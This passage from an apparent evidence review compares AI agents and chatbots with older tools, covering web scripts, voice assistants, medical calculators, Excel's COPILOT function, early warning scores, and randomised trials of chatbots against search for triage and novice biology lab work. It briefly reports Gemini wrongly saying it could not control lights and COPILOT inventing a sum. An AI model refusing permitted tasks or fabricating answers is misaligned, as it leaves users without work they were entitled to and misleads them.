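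On the other tasks, the script again succeeded every time. The agent succeeded in nine of ten runs on the share price, taking 110 seconds against the script's 54, and in six of ten on the invoices, taking 203 seconds against 20. Ten runs are too few to settle which is more reliable, since even the gap between ten successes and six is not statistically significant (p = 0.087). The speed differences are significant on both tasks.

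The agent was much quicker to set up. For the share price, writing its instructions took about 10 minutes, while building the script took about 38. For the invoices, the instructions took about 15 minutes and the script about four hours. The developer spent about two of those four hours learning to extract text from images and fixing a formatting mistake, which a more experienced developer could have avoided. Průcha and colleagues also measured setup time only up to the first successful run. The invoice agent later failed four runs in ten, so making it dependable would have taken longer than 15 minutes, if it was possible at all. Each invoice run cost about $0.28, or 7 cents an invoice. The researchers suggest that agents may suit small, occasional jobs, which fits the break-even example.

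Both the model and the software dated from 2025, and the software was a public beta that Anthropic did not recommend for real work. Agents have since become far better at operating websites, so the freezing is weak evidence of how a current agent would handle the moving form. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with a current agent.

Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *WebTestPilot*, separately tested whether tools could find the right page element after a redesign. They used 40 buttons, fields and other elements from Amazon, the US Postal Service and a document-management program. Some of the page changes were real, and the researchers made the others. Their tool, which uses a language model, found 39 of the 40. Three common kinds of script locator found 33, 32 and 29.

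These differences grow over a whole job, because one lost element stops a script. If each step had the same, independent chance of working after a redesign, a five-step job would still work 88% of the time with the AI tool and 38% of the time with the best locator. The test was small and run by the tool's own developers, but it shows the clearest measured advantage for language models on changing pages.

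Redesigns can also lower agents' success rates. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built copies of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web, and gave agents the same tasks on every design. Depending on the design, one small model completed 20% to 28% of the tasks when it read the pages' code, and 3% to 21% when it worked from screenshots with labels on the buttons. People completed about 97%.

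Training an agent on one version of a site can make it depend on that version, as a script does. Another small model, trained on the oldest design, solved 23% of the tasks there but only 10% on a modern design, where it had solved 19% without the training. Ishmam and Marino tested only small open models, which scored low on every design, and did not include a script. Larger models may well be less affected by design changes, but a buyer shouldn't assume that an agent will work as well after a redesign just because it reads the page.

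### Using a model to write and repair the script

A hybrid of agent and script can avoid paying a model for every click. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) describes one in which a language model looks at the page once and writes a fixed list of instructions, a person checks the list, and ordinary software runs it as often as necessary. Chundru estimates that 500 runs of a five-step job would cost $150 with an agent that consults the model at every step, or $15 if the agent could reuse 90% of its earlier work. With instructions written once, the model's fees would total less than 10 cents. The estimated $150 works out to 30 cents a run, not far from the 18.7 cents per report that Schulz and colleagues measured.

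The model produced usable instructions in 46 of 50 attempts for collecting business listings and in eight of ten for filling in forms. A person checks the instructions before they run, so a failed attempt mostly wastes time. The design also allows the model to be called again when a page changes, but Chundru, who works for the automation vendor Selfotix, did not test this over time.

There is some evidence that such repairs work. In the project with 320 questions, a language-model agent examined each page that had broken a script, rewrote the code and got every script running again. The repair began only when a script crashed or returned something empty or obviously wrong, so a plausible wrong answer would have gone unnoticed. Some repairs may not need a language model. *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) describes a script that tries ten other ways of finding a lost element. It recovered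 in under a second from an outdated locator that its developer had planted, but a single staged fault is very weak evidence.

In the invented example, cheaper repairs change the result. If a model rewrote the script after each redesign and a person checked it, at a total of $50 per redesign, three redesigns would cost $150 instead of $1,500. For 20,000 reports, the script would then cost $1,190 less than the agent. The clinic would use a language model only a few times a year, to repair the script it runs every day.

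### Voice assistants

Amazon and Google have replaced an existing tool on a much larger scale, by putting language models into voice assistants that used to match spoken commands to fixed rules. The public evidence consists of company statements and reviewers' impressions, and nobody seems to have published timings of the old and new assistants on the same commands. In *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025), a New York Times review republished in The Star, Amazon's Daniel Rausch explains that programmers built the old Alexa's functions, such as controlling timers and lamps, one by one. Language models made Alexa+ more creative but less reliable, and in an early internal demonstration it took more than 30 seconds to play a song. The reviewer could set three timers with one request, but Alexa+ ignored a request to cancel an alarm, which the old version had handled hundreds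 of times. The reviewer went back to the old version. A review quoted by Siegler describes waits of up to 15 seconds for some requests, but lights responded fast enough. Consumer Reports found Alexa+ much better overall, especially for controlling a smart home, with occasional glitches.

Google's new assistant, Gemini for Home, had similar trouble with simple commands. In March 2026, Google announced that it had made everyday commands 40% faster. Gizmodo's *Using Gemini to Turn on Your Lights Is Now 40% Faster* tested about six light commands and found most of them quick, but one took four seconds. Google's release notes (2026) reported that it cut up to 1.5 seconds from commands for lights and plugs in April, and that in May it reduced how often Gemini wrongly said it could not do tasks such as controlling the lights. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge,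 2026) reported that Google was still working on faster timers and alarms in November. Later that month, *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) reported that some people who had put off the change were now impressed by how quickly Gemini turned their lights on and off.

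## Calculators and scoring charts in medicine and spreadsheets

A sum has one right answer, and calculators have been producing it for decades at almost no cost. An AI system can't improve on that, so it can only save someone the work around the sum, such as finding the numbers in a patient's notes or remembering the formula. It can still get that work wrong when it has a calculator to use.

### Why a language model can get a sum wrong

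A language model writes its answer in tokens, choosing each one as a likely continuation of the text so far, so it can give the product of two numbers without carrying out the multiplication. It usually gets small sums right because it saw many of them in training, but with long decimals it may produce a number that only looks plausible. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found that models were often slightly off on powers and logarithms. The usual remedy is to have the model write the calculation as code or send the numbers to a calculator, so that an ordinary program does the arithmetic.

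This removes only one kind of error. Take the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which estimates how well a man's kidneys clear waste from the blood:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

One test case describes a man of 87 who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL. His creatinine clearance is 53 × 48 / 100.8, or 25.2 millilitres a minute. Doctors sometimes use a different weight in the formula, depending on the patient's build. This man's ideal weight for his height is 59.6 kg, and an agent that wrongly used it would get 31.3, which is 24% too high. A calculator would not prevent this error, because the arithmetic is correct and only the choice of weight is wrong.

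*MedCalc-Bench* (2024), which introduced the main benchmark for medical calculation tasks, distinguishes knowledge errors (using the wrong formula or rule), extraction errors (taking the wrong numbers from the notes) and computation errors. Running code fixes computation errors. A dedicated clinical calculator also prevents most knowledge errors, because the formula is built in, provided the agent picks the right calculator. Neither method detects extraction errors.

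### Scores on MedCalc-Bench

Each MedCalc-Bench question gives the model a patient's note and asks for one medical value. According to *Medmarks* (2026), the test has 20 questions for each of 55 calculators, some of which are equations while others add up points. An answer from an equation must be within 5% of the reference answer, and a points total must match exactly. In 2024 the best model, GPT-4, got 50.9% right after seeing one worked example.

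That low score is weak evidence of how useful a model would be in a hospital, because the test made models recall the formulas. Krohn-Grimberghe points out that doctors don't memorise them either. When the prompt included the benchmark's own description of each calculator, the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe estimated that GPT-5.2, with these descriptions and tools, would score about 95%. However, GPT-5.2 attempted only the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had failed, and the estimate assumes it would have got all the others right.

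The newest scores, from October 2026, are in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-5.5 look up the rules for each of the 55 calculators, write a program for each, test every program on eight training examples and repair the ones that failed. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read each patient's note and filled in the program's inputs. This hybrid scored 86.7% on a corrected version of the benchmark. The same small model scored 69.5% when trained to answer directly, and 14.0% with no training or examples. The researchers also cite a score of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing its own Python code, and they don't claim that the half-point difference is meaningful.

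Misread notes caused 80 of the hybrid's 146 wrong answers. In one case, a patient was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but the note didn't state that he had high cholesterol. The small model left out that risk factor, and the patient's heart score came to 4 instead of 5. The model extracted 97.5% of the inputs correctly, but the calculators need about six inputs each. If the errors were independent, about 14% of patients would have at least one wrong input.

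The other 66 wrong answers came from the programs. One searched a drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it matched the shorter word inside the longer one. It did the arithmetic correctly but used the conversion rate for the wrong steroid, and gave a dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. If replacing these programs with ones that people had checked removed all 66 errors, the score would rise to 92.7%, so the easiest improvement may be to use the calculators that hospitals already have.

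The calculators need checking too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators, which were published as the standard for judging models. One contained the misspelling "liver_diease", so it never added the points for liver disease to a patient's total.

None of these tests included a doctor with an ordinary calculator. Zhong and colleagues describe manual calculation as slow and prone to error, which is plausible, but they don't measure its speed or error rate. A doctor would probably know what atorvastatin is for, but might still mistype a number, such as 84 instead of 48. Without an error rate for doctors, nobody can tell whether 86.7% would be an improvement.

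### Giving a model dedicated calculators

In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (2025), Goodell and colleagues compared the effects of giving a model searchable reference material, a tool for running code, and calculators for specific medical tasks. The calculators helped most. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, they cut the rate of wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents built on LLaMA, Meta's open model, and from 64% to 4.8% for agents built on OpenAI's GPT.

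The advantage over running code makes sense, because code carries out whatever formula the model supplies from memory, even if it is wrong. The same problem occurred with GPT-5.5 in the study by Zhong and colleagues. When it wrote the 55 programs without looking anything up or repairing them, they gave the right answer 74% of the time, even with perfect inputs. Looking up the rules and making repairs raised this to 95%.

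Somebody has to build dedicated calculators, and people made the ones in Goodell's study by hand. *AgentMD* instead used a language model to turn descriptions in medical papers into more than 2,000 calculators. In a sample of 100, about 88% had correct logic. This approach greatly increases coverage, but a hospital would have to find the faulty calculators before anybody relied on them. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026), which tests agents on more complex calculations, warns that agents can also select the wrong tool, and a larger collection presumably gives them more chances to do so.

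The 4.8% is a strong result for the hybrid, but it doesn't count as beating the existing tool, because that tool did the arithmetic. The model added the ability to take a question in plain English and pass the right numbers to the tool.

### Microsoft's advice for Excel

Microsoft gave its customers similar advice about spreadsheets. In August 2025 it announced a COPILOT function for Excel, which let people put a request to a language model inside a formula. For example, =COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100) labelled a column of customer comments as positive or negative. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, the help page, recommended it for summarising, classifying and generating text, and told people not to use it for:

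- numerical calculations, where they should use native formulas such as SUM, AVERAGE and IF whenever they needed accuracy or the same result each time
- finding values in their own workbook, where they should use XLOOKUP
- financial reports, legal documents and other high-stakes work

It also warned that the COPILOT function's results could change over time even if the inputs did not. The function needed a subscription and an internet connection, and allowed 100 calculations every ten minutes. If the office wants the total value of its contracts, =SUM(B2:B100) gives the right total at no extra cost and updates it when a contract's value changes.

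A widely shared example shows that arithmetic wasn't the only danger. Someone typed =COPILOT("sum the numbers above") and got the wrong answer, 15. Office Watch's *Excel’s Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* repeated the test, got the same result and couldn't explain where the 15 had come from. The function probably had access only to cells named in the formula, and this formula named none. With no numbers to add, the model made up an answer, which SUM cannot do.

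The advice is now mostly of historical interest because Microsoft retired the function on September 14, 2026, while it was still in testing. Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) directs people to the Copilot side pane, a chat window beside the spreadsheet, and describes the change as streamlining. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) guesses that the real reason was cost, legal risk or security. The retirement is therefore not evidence that the function failed at arithmetic. Office Watch regretted losing its ability to analyse text, which no ordinary formula can do.

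### The National Early Warning Score

Some medical tools don't need a calculator. Nurses in British hospitals use a lookup table, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), to spot patients who are getting worse. They take routine measurements, find the points for each one and add them up. The chart below follows the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), which sets out the current version, NEWS2. The last column scores an invented patient.

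| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more | 22: 2 points |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less | 95%: 1 point |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | – | Oxygen | – | Air: 0 points |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more | 105: 1 point |
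| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more | 112: 2 points |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Confused or not fully awake | Alert: 0 points |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.5: 1 point |

The total is 7, the usual threshold for high risk. None of the measurements is alarming by itself, and the chart's value is that it adds up several mild abnormalities that a busy nurse might dismiss one at a time. (The full chart has a second oxygen scale for patients with a particular kind of breathing failure.)

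The chart is crude, though, and small differences can change the score a lot. If the same patient took 20 breaths a minute instead of 22 and had a pulse of 110 instead of 112, the total would be 4, below even the usual moderate-risk threshold of 5. The chart also doesn't account for whether the patient was better or worse an hour ago. People can also miscopy it. The Royal College of Nursing's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) for adults*, an online version, has "less than or equal to" signs in several places where the original has "greater than or equal to".

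### The chart against commercial AI scores

Hospitals can also buy software that calculates a risk score from a patient's electronic record. These products are prediction models rather than agents, because they leave any action to the staff. This section includes them because researchers compared them with the scoring chart already in use, on the same patients, and such comparisons are rare.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared three commercial AI scores with NEWS, NEWS2 and an older chart, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), using records from 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses in the north-eastern United States. The scores had to predict which patients would die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours. One of these outcomes occurred at some point in 4.6% of the stays.

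The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a score ranks a random patient who is about to deteriorate above a random patient who is not, with ties counting as half. Suppose two patients who deteriorate score 7 and 4, and three who don't score 5, 2 and 1. Pairing each patient who deteriorates with each who doesn't gives six pairs. The score ranks five of them correctly, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

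Even when a score has a high AUROC, most of its alerts can be false, because so few patients deteriorate. The researchers therefore also set a high-risk threshold for each of the six scores, so that all of them raised false alarms about as often as a NEWS of 7.

| Score | Type | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Chart | 0.831 | 15.8% | 6 hours |
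| NEWS | Chart | 0.829 | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 14.5% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Chart | 0.757 | 16.9% | 5 hours |

The last two columns are for the high-risk threshold. Deteriorations that a score never flagged count as zero hours of warning, so the Rothman Index's median of zero means that it missed more than half of them.

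eCART clearly beat the charts, and at all seven campuses. With a lower threshold, it would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS, a cut of 36%, while missing only 66 more of the 16,693 who deteriorated. It did give less warning at that threshold, a median of 22 hours compared with 31. Edelson and colleagues credit its success partly to dozens of extra inputs, including the fastest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure of the past day, which are just the kind of information the chart leaves out.

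The other two AI scores did no better overall than NEWS, a chart that a nurse can fill in by hand. Epic's index had a lower AUROC than NEWS at every campus. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) reports that hundreds of hospitals use Epic's index. The Rothman Index was ahead of NEWS at three campuses, behind at three and level at one.

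This ranking calls for some caution. Edelson and Churpek helped to develop eCART, and the authors' affiliations include AgileMD, which sells it. This casts more doubt on eCART's win than on that of NEWS, since the authors had no product that would benefit from NEWS doing well. Staff could also see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, and their reactions may have changed what happened to the patients. Two earlier studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, seemed to favor Epic's index over NEWS. They defined deterioration differently, and the Vanderbilt definition included calls to an emergency team, which staff may have made because of the index.

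The eCART team has since published *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025), but a repeat of the six-way comparison by people with no stake in any of the scores would be more convincing.

Better predictions don't necessarily help patients, either. Edelson and colleagues could not tell whether the scores identified any patients the staff weren't already worried about. A mediocre score may still help if it prompts staff to check on a patient. In a small study at Stanford, patients whose Epic score crossed the alert threshold seemed less likely to need emergency care than those below it. Testing that properly would take a randomised trial, and as of 2024 a systematic review had found only one that assigned individual patients to care with or without an early warning score. That trial found no significant difference in transfers to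 intensive care.

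## Randomised trials of chatbots against internet search

Someone with a bad headache can describe it to a chatbot or type it into Google. Either way, they have to decide whether to go to hospital. As with the hospital scores, good answers may not lead to better decisions, so researchers have to compare what people decide with the chatbot and without it.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each participant to use either the chatbot or internet search. The two groups should then be alike on average in knowledge, patience and skill at searching, so any difference in their results too large to be chance is probably due to the chatbot. If participants chose their own group, the chatbot users might be younger or better educated, and that could explain the difference instead.

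A randomised trial measures what the chatbot adds for a particular set of users. The result also depends on whether they use the chatbot instead of a search engine or alongside it. A chatbot can easily turn out worse than the search engine it replaces, but if people keep the search engine, the chatbot can only do harm by misleading them or wasting their time.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran the best-known trial of this kind in the autumn of 2024 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to play the patient in up to two of ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions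 they suspected.

Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four others, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions a patient might reasonably suspect. Participants got credit if they named any condition on the list.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the site of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

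When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%.

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing care. Across all four groups, 43.0% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and the paper's test statistics imply that each chatbot group was within two percentage points of the control group. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on such a difference is about six points, so the trial would probably have detected a ten-point benefit. A benefit that large was possible, since GPT-4o on its own chose the right care 64.7% of the time.

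The control group was clearly better at naming conditions, with odds of naming a relevant one 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that the control group succeeded 1.76 times as often. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the control group's success rate at more than 40%, and the odds imply that it was no higher than about 48%. The control group was also more likely to name the most dangerous conditions.

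### Where the conversations failed

The models' knowledge often didn't reach the person's final answer. In many conversations the right condition never came up, and when it did, the person often left it out.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
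| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants often gave the model too little information. Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

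The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario.

In one case, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to get emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, though Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency. Lumley (2026), in *Medical chatbots*, notes that sudden onset is a sign of something very serious, and that learning what to ask is an important part of a doctor's training. GPT-4o could have asked the first person how the headache started.

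People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The NHS website may have had an advantage because its pages list the symptoms of each condition, so readers can check whether they fit.

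Tests without real users would not have revealed these problems. Bean and colleagues scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

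Asking users what they thought would not have helped either. People who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they had made no better decisions.

None of the participants was ill, and each earned £2.25, so they may have tried less hard than a frightened patient would. The scenarios covered common conditions, and a chatbot might be more useful for a rare disease that people wouldn't think to search for.

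### What the public heard

The chatbot users were significantly worse than the control group at naming conditions. The abstract of *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes both of their results as "no better than the control group", which is true but understates this difference. Lumley overlooked the difference and read the trial as a tie, writing that the bots "weren't any worse than unaided lay people". Most of the control group also had help from search engines and the NHS website.

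In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues overstated their findings in the other direction, writing that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". That fits the result for naming conditions, but not the result for choosing care, which probably matters more to someone who is ill. The trial also didn't assign anyone specifically to search or to their own judgment, so it can't show that either one alone beats a chatbot.

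News coverage was often more careful. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reported that chatbots did not help patients make better decisions than other methods, such as a standard internet search. The press release, Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), suggested only that chatbots "may not help". Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, by a family doctor who co-authored the study, is the best short account. It reports that chatbot users were less likely to identify the condition and no better at deciding where to get help.

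### Trials with newer models

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and is far behind current models. But it named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the full scenario, so a newer model's extra medical knowledge could not raise that figure much. A model that asked better questions or gave one clear recommendation might help a lot more. According to an article written for Gavi, studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

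There is some evidence that how a tool asks questions matters. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, compared a language model with a symptom-assessment app, which leads the user through a series of questions. People's decisions about where to seek care improved from 53.2% correct to 64.5% with the app but did not improve with the language model. A buyer therefore has reason to compare a chatbot with such an app as well as with a search engine.

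A much larger trial in China has finished, but its registry entry includes no results. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, it enrolled 6,360 people and used 48 short cases. Each participant made a first guess without help, then used either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine and answered again. Recording the first guess is an improvement because it separates what people already knew from what the tool added. The researchers also gave the cases to 33 experienced doctors.

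The trial excludes people who finished implausibly fast, defined as under three minutes in the search group but under six in the DeepSeek group. The longer limit could remove more of the careless participants from the DeepSeek group and make DeepSeek look better than it is. The two DeepSeek models are less than a year newer than GPT-4o, so even this trial will not show how current models perform.

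Two smaller trials test ways to improve the conversation between user and chatbot. Tundra Space's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* lists a Beijing trial with a planned 525 participants, who use ChatGPT, Gemini or sources without AI. Some of them first learn a method for describing symptoms that takes about three minutes to use. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes a trial in Lahore that is due to finish in July 2027. It gives 220 people either the ordinary GPT-4o or a version told to ask about symptoms before it suggests anything. Both Lahore groups use a chatbot, so that trial can show whether the questions help but not whether the improved chatbot beats search.

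### Novices in the laboratory

AI companies and governments also use this design to study the risk that chatbots could help untrained people acquire biological laboratory skills that they might misuse. Researchers often call the gain from AI "uplift", although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

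The early studies tested planning on paper. At the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams draw up plans with or without a chatbot. Experts then judged how workable the plans were, and their ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues (2024) gave 50 experts and 50 students either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

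Anthropic later reported a less reassuring result in its safety report for Claude Opus 4 (2025). In a two-day planning exercise, people with the model scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Each group had about ten members or fewer, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The exercise also tested only written plans, and someone with a better plan might still fail in the lab.

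Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work directly. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a laboratory without human guidance. Seventy-six people had only the internet. The other 77 also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups.

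The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed it, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The chatbot group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was 68.8% with chatbots against 55.3% with the internet alone (p = 0.059).

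Hong and colleagues also looked at partial progress, and the chatbot group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. They chose this analysis after the trial, and the estimate's 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest reduction to a large increase.

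Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, the people without chatbots became more convinced that chatbots would have helped them, while the people who had them became less convinced.

The trial used models from mid-2025. Today's models are much stronger, so even a firm result would be weak evidence of what a novice could do with them.

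### What a tie means

A tie between chatbot and search was bad news in the medical trial but reasonably good news in the laboratory trial. Health services are considering chatbots as a first point of contact for patients, and if patients choose no better with a chatbot than with a free website, there isn't much reason to pay for one. In the laboratory trial, a tie suggests that releasing the model would not enable many more people to do harm.

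Small trials can easily miss a real difference or show a false one. Suppose three of ten people succeed at a task with a chatbot and one of ten succeeds with search. The success rate is three times as high with the chatbot, but the difference is not statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.58). Based on that result, a health service might reject a chatbot that would have helped its patients choose medical care, or a developer might release a model that triples the risk of someone completing a dangerous task. Luck can also produce a large gain in a tiny trial, and large gains get attention.

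The laboratory trial's 153 participants were too few for its main outcome, because so few of them completed the sequence. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the chatbot group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the chatbots could have cut the success rate by three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. If they had doubled it, a trial of this size would probably have missed the effect. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

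*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges that no size is objectively best for such a study, but argues that this doesn't make small ones sufficient. Large studies are expensive, though, because researchers have to watch the participants throughout, both for safety and to collect data.

The burden of proof should also depend on the claim. A company selling a medical chatbot should have to show a benefit, while a developer claiming that a model adds no danger should have to show that any increase is smaller than some limit, as in a non-inferiority trial. A finding of no significant difference is not enough to show either. Hong and colleagues' result would meet a limit set at a tripling of the success rate but not one set at a doubling, since their interval goes up to 2.62.

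### The marginal-risk argument

The laboratory trials measure only the danger that a chatbot adds to what the internet already allows. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explained the reasoning in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper about models that anyone can download and modify. They argued for assessing a model's marginal risk, the extra risk compared with existing technology, because a search engine may produce the same dangerous information as the model.

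Their framework starts with a specific threat, such as a certain kind of attack by a certain kind of person. The assessor works out how large the risk already is without the model and how well existing defences handle it. The assessor then has to give evidence of how much risk the model adds and how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on misuse had skipped some of these steps, and that many areas, including biology, had too little evidence to establish the marginal risk.

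The argument is good for decisions about a single model. Withholding the model would prevent only the harm it adds, so only that harm should be weighed against its benefits. Without a control group, a developer could cause alarm by listing dangerous questions that the model answers correctly, even if the answers are also in an encyclopedia.

Comparing each new model with the latest tools works less well for a series of models, because small increases in risk can add up without any single trial detecting them. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing some dangerous task with today's tools, and each of the next five models raises that chance by a fifth compared with the one before. A trial of any one model with a few hundred people would probably find no significant difference. But after five models, the chance is 12.4%, about two and a half times what it was.

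### When the search engine contains AI

*Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* notes that Google and Bing now put AI answers in their search results, including for medical queries. These answers were still in limited use when Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024. If someone repeated the trial today with the same instructions, many people in the control group would read a language model's answer without having asked for one.

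A tie would then be hard to interpret. In a medical trial, it might mean that the chatbot is no use, or that both groups got the same useful advice from AI. In a laboratory trial, it could look reassuring even if AI had made both groups more capable.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, warns that AI in search engines makes the control group less "clean" and suggests restricting which sites that group can use. Researchers have tried several ways to keep AI out of the control group. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the participants' laptops and on the network. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of people reproducing the results of research papers, the group without AI had to add "-ai" to every Google query to suppress the AI summary. The Lahore trial uses a browser extension.

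These measures are imperfect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that participants can use AI at home after a session. Four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' internet group admitted to using it occasionally, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. Blocking the summary also doesn't remove web pages that a language model wrote.

Even perfect blocking would create a problem, because fewer and fewer people use a search engine without AI. Google now includes AI answers, so a trial meant to advise patients on whether to use Google or a chatbot should leave those answers on. A trial meant to measure how much danger AI has added in total should turn them off, and should keep the same AI-free internet as its baseline when the next model comes out. A trial could serve both purposes by comparing three groups, using AI-free search, ordinary search and a chatbot, but it would need 50% more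 people than a trial with two groups of the same size.

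## Tuning a model: agents against classical optimisers

Trials with people are slow, and it is increasingly hard to keep AI out of the control group. Testing agents on tuning a machine-learning model avoids both problems, because a computer scores every attempt and the older tuning tools contain no language model.

Before training a model, somebody has to choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not change. They include the number of layers in the network, the amount of data it processes at once, and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network's internal numbers. The best value of one setting often depends on the others, so tuning them one at a time can miss good combinations. Trying every combination is impractical, because three values for each of 14 settings make about 4.8 million combinations, which would take 45 years to test at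 five minutes each.

### Three older methods

Random search picks each setting at random from a range and keeps the best combination it finds. It ignores the results of earlier trials, which makes it a useful minimum standard for other methods.

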